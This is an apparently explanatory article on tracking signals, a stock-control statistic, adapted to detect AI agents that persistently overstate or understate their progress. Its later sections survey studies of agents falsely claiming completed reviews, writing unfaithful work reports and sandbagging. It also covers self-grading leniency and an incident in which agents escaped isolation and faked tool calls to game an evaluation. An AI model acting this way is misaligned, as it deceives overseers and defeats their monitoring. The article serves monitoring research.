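# Tracking signals for detecting directional misreporting by AI agents

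## Signed error, bias and the tracking signal

A tracking signal is a running statistic used to detect when forecasts err persistently in one direction. Forecasters add up the signed errors, so that overshoots and undershoots cancel, and divide the total by the average size of an error. The result tends to stay near zero unless the forecasts are biased, in which case it moves away from zero and triggers an alarm once it passes a set limit. The method comes from stock control, where firms have used it since around 1960 to monitor sales forecasts.

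The arithmetic suits any source that repeatedly makes claims someone can later check, including AI agents. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a multi-step task, such as fixing a bug in a codebase, and then reports how the work went. People who give work to agents plan around those reports. Scattered mistakes partly cancel over a month of work, but reports that err more in one direction than the other (directional misreporting) skew plans in the same direction. No published study appears to have applied a classical tracking signal to agents' self-reports, so its properties are known mainly from demand forecasts, which behave differently in some respects.

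### Origins in stock control

*Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) traces the forecasting method behind the tracking signal to the Second World War. In 1944 Robert G. Brown, an operations research analyst for the US Navy, was modelling submarine movements so that destroyer crews could estimate a target's velocity and how far ahead of it to fire depth charges. His model was essentially exponential smoothing, a running average that gives the newest observation the most weight and older ones progressively less. In the early 1950s Brown adapted it to forecast demand for spare parts in Navy stores. It needed far less stored data than an ordinary moving average, and the Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems. Brown explained the method to a wider audience in books published in 1959 and 1963.

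Each new forecast is the old one plus a fraction of the latest error. IBM's *IMPACT* (1962), a manual for distributors, gives the example of an item with average sales of 19 units a month that then sells 21. With a fraction of 0.1, the new average is 19.2. A small fraction keeps the forecast steady but makes it slow to follow real changes in demand. *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes* (Gardner, 1985) explains that customer service deteriorates when a rise in demand goes unnoticed, and excess stock builds up after an unnoticed fall.

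A shopkeeper with fifty products would spot this by eye. But IBM considered it not unusual for a wholesaler to carry between 10,000 and more than 100,000 items, and Winters's 1960 article *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* assumed that a firm needed routine forecasts for thousands of products. Nobody could read that many forecasts every month, so the system had to pick out the few that needed a person's attention. Brown's tracking signal did this with little computation. According to IBM's *System/360 Inventory Control Application Description* (1968), the computer kept two running figures for each item, the average size of its errors and their signed sum, and flagged the item for examination when the ratio of the two went outside set limits.

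In 1964 D. W. Trigg proposed the smoothed-error signal, which replaces the running total with a weighted average of recent errors. In the same year Harrison and Davies, in *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques for the Control of Routine Forecasts*, applied cumulative-sum methods from industrial process control to forecasting. Lewis (1971), in *Statistical monitoring techniques*, described these as the two most widely used monitoring methods of the day and suggested them to doctors, an early attempt to extend them beyond inventory control. Gardner left tracking signals out of the 2005 review because the subject had vanished from the literature since 1985, but they remained in business software. SAP's documentation page *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes a system that calculates the signal at every forecast.

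### Signed error, bias and noise

The signed error of a report is the reported value minus the true value. If an agent has finished seven subtasks and reports nine, the signed error is +2, and if it reports five, the error is −2. A positive error means over-reporting. Forecasting texts usually define error as actual minus forecast, so the sign has to be flipped when moving between the two literatures.

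The mean absolute deviation, or MAD, is the average size of the errors with their signs ignored. Four errors of +2, −2, +2 and −2 have a MAD of 2 and a mean of zero. Four errors of +2 have the same MAD, but their mean is +2. The second series looks biased: bias is a mean signed error that differs from zero, whatever the cause. Noise is the scatter of individual errors around that mean, so that

signed error = bias + noise

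and no single error reveals how much of it belongs to each part. The difference shows only over a series, because noise tends to average out and bias does not. Even then the average of a short series will miss zero by some amount through luck alone. A monitor has to judge whether it has missed by more than the noise can explain.

### The running-sum signal

Brown's version, the running-sum signal, makes that judgement with one division. After *n* reports with signed errors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ,

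running-sum signal = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / MAD

Dividing by the MAD puts every series on a common scale. A total miss of 50 units matters far more for a product that sells ten a month than for one whose monthly sales swing by hundreds. A statistician today would more naturally divide by a standard deviation. McGraw-Hill Education's *Forecasting*, a chapter from an operations management textbook, attributes the use of the MAD to the fact that average deviations were much easier to calculate before businesses had computers.

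The customary limit is 4 in either direction. IBM recommended it in 1962 as an example, the textbook gives 4 or 5 as common practice, and SAP's software defaults to 4.00. According to IBM, a forecast whose errors are random has a 5% chance of being outside the limits at any one check. Under the manual's procedure, the investigator notes a first breach and waits for the next forecast, because the breach may be bad luck or may have a cause not yet known, such as a competitor's price cut. If the signal is still outside the limits, the investigator resets the running sum to zero and looks for the cause. Without the reset, the old errors would keep setting off alarms after the repair.

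Rearranging the formula shows that the signal equals the number of reports multiplied by the ratio of the mean error to the MAD. A consistent bias therefore raises the signal with each report. If the mean error is a quarter of the MAD, the signal reaches 4 after about sixteen reports. When the MAD is a plain average over the same reports, the mean error cannot exceed it, so the signal cannot exceed the number of reports, and four reports cannot take it past a limit of 4, however large their errors are.

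Cancellation is also the method's main weakness. The textbook gives an example of 24 months of attendance at financial planning seminars, where the forecasts were too low for four months, too high for six, too low for six and too high for another six. The errors follow a pattern, but the tracking signal, calculated from month 10, stays between −3.86 and +2.65 and never exceeds its limits. The textbook favors a control chart, which plots each error separately. An agent that overstated its success on hard tasks and understated it on easy ones could escape detection in the same way, because its errors would sum to nearly zero even though hardly any of its reports could be trusted.

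### Agents' reports and a worked example

Agents make three kinds of report that can be scored this way. A progress report states how much of the work the agent has done, for instance that all the tests pass. A capability report states what the agent can do in general, such as the share of a set of problems it expects to solve. A confidence report gives a probability for one particular answer or task.

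Confidence gives the simplest arithmetic. Suppose an agent states an 80% chance of success on each of ten coding tasks, and six succeed. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Each success then has a signed error of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and each failure has an error of 0.8 − 0 = +0.8. No single failure proves the agent wrong, since an honest 80% allows for one failure in five. Over the ten tasks the errors sum to

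6 × (−0.2) + 4 × (+0.8) = +2.0

which is simply the eight successes that the agent's figures implied minus the six that occurred. The MAD is (6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.44, and the signal is 2.0 / 0.44, or about 4.5. By the stockroom rule the alarm rings, and it points to overconfidence.

The scores researchers usually apply to stated probabilities would not have shown the direction of the error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and squaring removes the sign. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, ignoring their signs. For example, suppose a second agent states a 20% chance of success on each of ten tasks, and four succeed.

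| | States 80%, six of ten succeed | States 20%, four of ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum of signed errors | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Running-sum signal | +4.5 | −4.5 |

The first three measures cannot tell the optimist from the pessimist. Yet a user would want to treat the two quite differently, checking the first agent's work more often and giving the second harder jobs. (A calibration plot, which draws success rates against stated confidence, does show the direction. It is the single-number summaries that drop it.)

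The sign of the error also does not show why an agent's reports lean one way, so "directional misreporting" describes the numbers without implying intent. Honest miscalibration means that the agent's stated probabilities do not match its success rates, with no attempt to mislead. Overclaiming means stating that work was done when the agent's own record shows that it was not. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's capability on an evaluation, and it may leave no trace in the errors if the agent lowers its forecast along with its score.

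### False alarms, run length and power

It is unclear how much the alarm in the ten-task example is worth. One reason for caution is that an early alarm can depend on the order of the results. If all six successes had come first, the errors after the sixth task would have summed to −1.2 with a MAD of 0.2, giving a signal of −6.0. The monitor would have raised an alarm for underconfidence, then one for overconfidence four tasks later. A plain average of a handful of errors is a poor guide to their usual size. Gardner's 1985 simulations avoided this problem by starting from the correct MAD and letting each series run for 20 periods before switching the alarm on. Gardner wrote that how to start a signal with little history still needed research.

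The limit of 4 is also less reliable than its long use suggests. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) reports that published limits can produce false alarms at rates substantially different from those advertised. In Gardner's simulations, the limit that kept false alarms about 100 periods apart ranged from roughly 4.0 to 6.3, depending on how quickly the forecast and the MAD responded to new data. Those forecasts used exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast towards the truth after every miss and so limits the running sum. An agent that states 80% on task after task makes no such correction, so its sum can move far from zero without any bias.

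A false alarm is one that is raised when there is no bias. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. At IBM's 5%, a wholesaler with 10,000 unbiased forecasts a month would have about 500 of them flagged each month, which helps explain the advice to wait for a second breach.

The average run length is the mean number of reports before an alarm. It should be long when there is no bias, since every alarm is then false, and short when there is a bias of a given size, since it then measures the delay in detection. Small biases are slow to detect, even in simulated data that behave exactly as the method assumes. Gardner simulated 1,000 series for each setting. In one setting, where false alarms were about 100 periods apart, the running-sum signal took an average of 17.8 periods to detect a shift in demand of half a standard deviation (a common measure of the spread of the data) and 2.8 periods to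 detect a shift of three standard deviations.

Power is the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size. If a test on fifty reports has a power of 0.8 against agents that overstate their chances by ten percentage points, it will catch about eight in ten such agents and miss the other two. Raising the limit reduces both false alarms and power. To get fewer false alarms and more power, a monitor needs more reports or less noise in each.

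## Turning an agent's reports into signed errors

In a stockroom, the true value used to calculate each signed error was last month's sales. With agents, somebody has to decide what counts as true and how to measure it, and any mistake in the measurement enters the series along with the agent's own mistakes. The running sum cannot separate the two, so a grader that is too generous has the same effect on it as an agent that is too modest.

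### What each kind of report is compared with

| Report | What the agent gives | What counts as the truth | When the truth arrives | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | The stage a task has reached | The stage that the records of the work show | At once | Stage named − stage reached |
| Capability | The share of a problem set it expects to solve | The share it solves | After the whole set | Predicted score − measured score |
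| Confidence | A probability of success on one task | 1 for success, 0 for failure | After grading | Stated probability − outcome |

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, built a progress series on τ²-bench, where agents help simulated customers of a telecom company or a shop. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, meaning that it was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or was done. To find the true stage, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state before looking at the tag. The state doesn't show whether an agent has gathered enough information, so they accepted either of the first two tags until something had changed. This leaves three stages, which can be numbered 1 to 3, and the error is the reported stage minus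 the true one. When the work is half finished, an agent that reports being done has an error of +1, and one that reports still getting ready has an error of −1.

The numbers only show the order of the stages, and the step from "under way" to "done" may matter far more to a user than the step before it. It is therefore safer to count the signs of the errors than to treat them as distances. Errors also cannot be positive at the last stage or negative at the first. An agent that picked among the three stages at random would have an average error of +1 before acting, 0 in the middle and −1 at the end, so its total would depend on how many messages it sent at each stage. Keeping a separate series for each stage avoids this, and the errors of real agents do differ by stage.

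Often an agent's only progress report is that the job is done. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the error is the claim minus the result, which gives +1 for a false claim of success, −1 for finished work reported as failed, and 0 for an accurate report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied such claims on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where agents write "success" or "fail" to a database and a program checks the result. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, and Advani excluded them as uninformative. The mean error of such an agent is its failure rate. Advani also examined only failed runs, which is enough to study false success but not to build a tracking signal, because an agent can't under-report a job that has failed.

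A capability report gives one error per problem set, so the series of errors grows slowly. The measured score is also noisy. If an agent has a 35% chance of solving each task, its score on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The score also depends on how hard the evaluators worked to draw out the agent's best performance.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, derive something close to a capability error from confidence reports. They collected a probability of success for each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, and subtracted the success rate from the average probability. This is the mean of the individual confidence errors under another name, so a monitor should not count the two as separate evidence. The probabilities came from a second agent running on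 the same model as the one that did the coding, which makes them forecasts about a copy. (For questions whose answers never become known, a monitor can ask for the probability of a statement and of its opposite, and check that the two add up to one.)

### Sources of truth

Kaddour and colleagues took their outcomes from hidden tests, which are programs the agent cannot see that check its code. Tests are fast and hold every agent to the same standard, but they often make mistakes. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the company Datacurve examined attempts at 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark and relied on a model to judge which solutions were correct. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*,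 which drew on five engineers' reviews of each suspect task, also estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others check so little of the requested feature that they accept incomplete work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of an older benchmark, limited to problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

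Researchers can easily mistake these faults for the agent's. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in a set of automatic checks for coding agents, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. Adding tests solves only part of the problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the tests of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and the researchers' new tests caught 264 of them.

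Published error rates also have different denominators. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), 4 of the 216 patches that passed the original tests failed a fuller set, so 1.85% of the passing patches were wrong. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), two authors inspected 50 test failures and judged three to be valid repairs, so 6% of the failing patches were right. To correct an error series, a monitor needs the share of wrong patches that pass and the share of right patches that fail, which can be quite different from the published figures. Suppose an agent solves 35 of 100 tasks, and the tests pass all 35 correct patches and 10% of the 65 wrong ones. Then 41.5 patches pass, and 6.5 of them, or 16%, are wrong.

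Records of what happened avoid some of these problems because they involve no judgement of quality. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and used the log of tool calls to see which files they had opened. They counted a file as opened once the agent, or a subagent (a helper it had started), had received a line found in no other file in the set. The signed error would be the share of files the agent claims to have read minus the share in the log. Because a single line is enough for a file to count, this measure is more likely to understate over-reporting than to overstate it. A replayed environment can still leave the accuracy of a report open to dispute. On 20 of the telecom tasks in Wang and colleagues' study, the right ending was to transfer the customer to a human, and an agent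 could reasonably doubt that "completed" describes a problem it has passed to someone else.

People can judge things that no test covers, but they are slower and less consistent. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of those. Their acceptance rate for AI-written code was about 35 percentage points below its pass rate in the automatic tests, or 24 points after METR adjusted for the reviewers' strictness with human work. If a monitor used the maintainers' decisions as the truth, an agent that forecast its test results perfectly would look about 35 points overconfident. Many of the rejections were for code quality, which the agent had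 not been forecasting. The question put to the agent therefore has to match the grader's standard.

Grading by a model is cheap enough to apply to every report, but Advani found that model graders were poor at telling false claims of success from true ones in customer-service transcripts. Advani measured this by AUROC, the chance that a grader ranks a random true claim and a random false one in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. None of the five graders exceeded 0.65 under any of the prompts, even with the full task specification. They gave higher completion scores to transcripts with confident closing messages, whether or not the task had succeeded.

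This kind of error is a particular problem for a tracking signal because it moves the measured outcome towards the report. If an agent claims success on all 100 tasks but succeeds on 35, its true mean error is +65 points. If the grader accepts half of the false claims, measured success rises to 67.5% and the apparent error falls to +32.5 points.

### Models grading their own actions

A monitor could save money by asking the agent, in a follow-up question, whether its work was correct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the grade, using ten models and four coding and tool-use datasets. It compared ratings of the same action in different places in a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a fresh context as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same reply that produced it, or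 in a later turn with the action shown as its own earlier output.

For the coding test, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, the predecessor of the benchmarks above, and rated their correctness, with the official tests as ground truth. In a fresh context, the ratings separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 for ratings in the same reply and 0.92 for ratings in the later turn. Outside a fresh context, ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones, which would hide over-reporting. The effect on safety judgements could be larger. In one setting, where planted comments had led the model to write insecure code, it was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, and 0 when the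 leak was its own previous action.

Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The leniency came from the patch's place in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. With patches from another model, AUROC in the coding test stayed at 0.99 in every format. A developer who validates a grader on a fixed set of other models' patches would therefore miss the problem.

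Khullar and colleagues did not test long agent runs, where the effect could be larger or smaller. The obvious precaution is to grade in a new context. Using a different model does not guarantee stricter grading. Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro rated patches by GPT-5.2-Codex 19 points more likely to succeed than its own. The gap between an AUROC of 0.99 here and 0.65 in Advani's transcripts is also a reason to measure a grader's accuracy on the task at hand.

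### How bad truth data creates false bias

Suppose an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks and honestly says so. Its grader recognizes every success but also passes 10% of the failed work. Measured success is

0.35 + 0.10 × 0.65 = 0.415

and the agent appears to under-report by 6.5 points. More generally, if the grader passes a share *a* of correct work and a share *b* of failed work, then

measured success = *a* × true success + *b* × (1 − true success)

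The table applies this to honest agents of different ability, first with the 10% grader and then with the error rates that Datacurve found for SWE-bench Pro (*a* = 0.76, *b* = 0.085).

| True success rate, honestly reported | Apparent bias, 10% of failed work passes | Apparent bias, SWE-bench Pro error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −8.0 points | −2.0 points |
| 35% | −6.5 points | +2.9 points |
| 60% | −4.0 points | +11.0 points |
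| 80% | −2.0 points | +17.5 points |

In the last column, the false bias changes sign at a success rate of about 26%. An honest agent that improved from 20% to 80% would seem to grow steadily more overconfident, and a tracking signal would flag it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a grader that makes both kinds of mistake usually overstates low success rates and understates high ones.

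The repair is to solve the equation for the true rate:

true success = (measured success − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the 10% grader, this gives (0.415 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.35, the correct rate. Applied to individual reports, the same correction counts a pass as (1 − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) and a fail as −*b* / (*a* − *b*), which here are 1 and −0.11. The average is correct even though some outcomes are negative. With Datacurve's rates, the 35% that Kaddour and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2-Codex becomes 39%, so test errors of that size would account for about four points of any apparent overconfidence.

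Somebody has to measure *a* and *b*, normally by having people grade a sample that the automatic grader has also graded. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends recording how many wrong patches a check catches, how many correct ones it keeps, how many cases stay unresolved and what the checking costs. The sample may need to be large. Lee and colleagues give an example in which a grader passes 30% of failed work and fails 10% of correct work, and about 200 human-graded cases bring the uncertainty interval below ten points. The correction may not work for a weak grader. If the grader passes 60% of correct work and 40% of failed work, the correction divides by the difference, 0.2, so each point of error in the measured rate becomes five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can amplify bias in this way when the human-graded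 sample does not match the work under test. If the grader tends to follow the agent's claims, the monitor needs one pair of rates for tasks the agent reports as successes and another for those it reports as failures.

An agent's reports can look biased when they aren't, even if every recorded outcome is correct, because successes and failures may not be equally likely to be recorded. Suppose an agent states 60% on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on exactly 60. The monitor confirms every success but only half of the 40 failures, perhaps because crashed runs leave no result. The record then contains 60 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 75%, so the agent's accurate 60% looks 15 points too low. If instead users report every failure but confirm only half the successes, the record contains 30 successes and 40 failures, a success rate of about 43%, and the same agent looks 17 points overconfident.

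More data of the same kind would not help, but the monitor could choose at random, before any results are in, which reports to check, and then follow each one until the result is known. If that isn't possible, it can at least count the tasks with no known result. In the 75% example there are 20, so the true success rate lies between 60% and 80%, and the agent's figure of 60% is consistent with the evidence.

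### Missing, late and overlapping reports

An agent that gives no report has no signed error. Entering a zero would count the missing report as accurate, and entering the lowest stage would record under-reporting that didn't happen. Many reports can be missing. Of the eleven models that Wang and colleagues ran on all the telecom tasks, seven supplied the stage tag at 93% or more of the points where it was due, and the other four at no more than about 10%. Advani set aside 3,120 AppWorld runs in which the agent stopped without writing any status. If agents tend to stop reporting when the work is going badly, the remaining reports will make them look better than they are, so the share of missing reports needs its own chart.

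Malformed reports should be counted separately from wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra put its tags inside JSON, a structured data format, so the strict parser rejected every one and the model scored 0% at all stages. Once Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper, the tags were correct 99.6% of the time before the agent had acted, 100% mid-task and 48.1% at completion. The 0% score would have been a fair measure of how well the model followed instructions, but treating it as a measure of bias would have been badly misleading.

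Reports written in prose must be interpreted before an error can be calculated. Advani used lists of phrases to decide whether a closing message claimed success, and human readers agreed with the result in 91.5% of 200 cases. GPT-5 agreed with the human readers in 83.5%. Smyth and colleagues used a model to interpret the reports, but gave it the agent's final report and a list of the files opened, so it didn't have to work out from the transcript what the agent had done.

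Late outcomes produce a temporary form of selective confirmation. If a failed change is detected within minutes but a successful one waits a week for review, the newest results will be mostly failures, and the agent will look overconfident until the successes are confirmed. Grouping reports by the date the agent made them, and adding each group to the series only after a fixed deadline, removes most of this effect.

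Several reports may also share one outcome. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates before each task, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and after it, all for one test result. If an agent says 80% each time and the task fails, the five errors add up to +4.0, although the agent has been wrong about only one task. Treating the five errors as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The monitor can instead average them into one error per task or keep a separate series for each point in the work. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent either, because a faulty test can affect every attempt. The tests in *SWE-Duel* rejected three valid repairs, which came from only two tasks.

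### Adding easy and hard tasks together

Confidence errors vary in size even for a perfectly honest agent. A forecast of 50% always misses by 0.5, while a forecast of 95% usually misses by only 0.05 and occasionally by 0.95. If an agent states a probability *p* and is right about it, its error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 for the first forecast and about 0.22 for the second. Dividing each error by its own standard deviation puts them on a common scale:

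scaled error = (*p* − outcome) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

If the agent is honest, each scaled error then has a standard deviation of 1, however difficult the task is. The scale comes from the agent's own statement, so the monitor does not have to estimate a MAD from a few early errors.

In the earlier example, the agent stated an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and succeeded on six. Dividing each error by √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 makes each success count −0.5 and each failure +2, for a total of +5. For an honest agent, the sum of ten independent scaled errors has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so this total is 1.6 standard deviations above zero. An agent with a true 80% chance on each task would succeed on six or fewer about 12% of the time, so the running-sum signal of 4.5 passed its limit on weak evidence.

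Scaling gives great weight to failures at stated probabilities near 100%. A failure at 99% counts +9.9, about as much as ten failures at 50%, and a failure at 100% would require division by zero. This matters in practice because Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting work averaged 99%. A monitor can cap stated probabilities at, say, 1% and 99% before scaling, and separately count failures on tasks the agent called certain.

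## The direction and size of errors in reports of progress and completion

Published evidence suggests that agents tend to overstate how much they have done when they report finished work, often by a wide margin. When they report on work still under way, their most common error is to understate progress by naming a stage they have already passed. Much of this evidence comes from tests designed to elicit errors, so it is a better guide to the direction of errors than to their size.

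### False claims of a complete review

The most detailed figures on false completion claims come from OverclaimBench, the benchmark that Smyth and colleagues built around their logs of opened files. Its five jobs are turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files for each job fit into every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to exaggerate.

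Twelve models did each job twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. In 409 of these incomplete reviews (52.8%), it claimed to have read everything. In another 213 (27.5%), it neither claimed this nor mentioned the unopened files. It admitted the omission in the remaining 152. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silent omissions as misleading, so by their count 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

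Those percentages leave out the complete reviews, which a monitor would also see. If an explicit false claim counts as +1 and every other report as 0, the mean signed error is 409 / 1,140, or +0.36 per review. Counting omissions as well raises it to +0.55. Either figure is the product of two rates:

mean error = share of reviews left incomplete × share of those misreported

For explicit claims, this is 0.679 × 0.528 = 0.36. An agent that moves to easier work will therefore look more honest because it finishes more often. The two rates can also change independently. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six models to delegate parts of the review to subagents. Delegation raised the share of complete reviews, but 50.3% of the delegated reviews that stayed incomplete contained an explicit overclaim. Among the Claude models, delegation increased the share of incomplete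 reviews that had misleading reports.

The models differed more in how they misled than in how often. The table shows six of them, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
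| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It was about three quarters for both Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6, but Fable 5 nearly always made an explicit claim, while Grok-4.6 usually made none. A monitor that scored only explicit claims would give Fable 5 a mean error of +0.39 and Grok-4.6 only +0.08. If it treated silence as a claim of completeness, the figures would be +0.40 and +0.62, and Grok-4.6 would look like the worse over-reporter. Designers therefore have to decide how the monitor scores omissions before comparing agents.

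An error of +1 is a poor measure of how much work the agent skipped, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The score based on shares of files, described earlier, would distinguish the two cases.

Agents that skipped files missed more of the one to four defects planted in each set. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, so a false claim is not a sign of especially poor work. But an admission warns the user that defects may remain. Whether an agent found a defect depended mostly on whether it had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence for them, and 1.8% when they had not.

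These rates come from demanding reviews and are not a base rate for all agent work. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the jobs harder on Claude models.

The benchmark also cannot detect under-reporting, because a run in which the agent opened every file counts as complete whatever the agent wrote about it. A tracking signal would not work under this scoring. If no error can be negative, the mean error equals the MAD, and the running-sum signal equals the number of reports once any report is false. The signal would pass the limit of 4 at the fifth report whether the agent had overclaimed once or every time. Where the records can reveal only overclaims, a monitor should compare the rate of overclaims with an expected rate.

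### Reports from everyday coding work

Agents also often make false or unsupported claims when reporting on ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled one report per session from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log publicly. They compared each report's claims with the records of what the agent had done up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support.

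The rate per claim is lower, at about a fifth. This estimate comes from the published precision and recall of an automatic detector that Yang and colleagues tested on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports. If every report made six claims and each claim were independently unfaithful at that rate, about three in four reports would contain an unfaithful claim. The actual figure was 37%, which suggests that unfaithful claims cluster in certain reports, although differences in report length explain part of the gap. A monitor should therefore record one error for each report that contains unfaithful claims, rather than one for each unfaithful claim.

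An unfaithful report is not necessarily too favorable. To classify the errors, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for.

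Many of the remaining claims have no obvious direction. Some credited work to the wrong file or version, and others gave a faulty technical explanation. One agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when there were ten, which if anything understates progress. The 69.3% probably exaggerates the tendency to overstate success, because the way the claims were found favors errors of that kind. A user whose program still crashes is likely to challenge a claim of success, but few people complain that an agent understated its progress. The 69.3% also comes from a different sample than the 37.24%, so multiplying the two would not give the share of reports that overstate success.

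Yang and colleagues found their challenged claims through an earlier, larger analysis, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The search found 16,118 such episodes, of which 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, typically a premature claim that something worked or was finished. That is about 3,600 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. The count excludes errors that the developer never noticed or fixed without comment.

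Self-reporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. Complaints per developer message fell over the same period, so the growing share does not show that false reports became more frequent. The rise was also not statistically significant within either setting that Tang and colleagues examined, code editors or the command line. Self-reporting made up 26.66% of complaints in command-line sessions, against 20.36% in editors, and command-line sessions became more common in the later months, which may account for some of the overall rise.

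The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because SWE-chat is one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. Claude models produced 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses labeled by model, so its rates may not hold for agents from other developers.

### Findings from developers and evaluators

AI developers have begun to measure the same behavior. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (the test reports a developer publishes with a new model) include scores for false completion claims by the Claude 5 models, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding traffic.

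Misreporting seems to have fallen sharply on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench, so a rate measured on one kind of work is a poor starting value for a monitor on another.

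New versions do not always improve. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of the current Mythos 5.2, as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows operators' instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This differs from an unprompted overclaim, and its direction depends on what the operator wants the agent to say, but it is still a reason to estimate the expected bias again after every model update.

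METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose review of code changes appears above, also reports that models overclaim. Smyth and colleagues cite its findings that agents in some cases fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks. METR also investigated an incident in which agents that should have been isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways to tamper with those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. Logs can therefore be used to check an agent's reports only if the agent cannot write to them.

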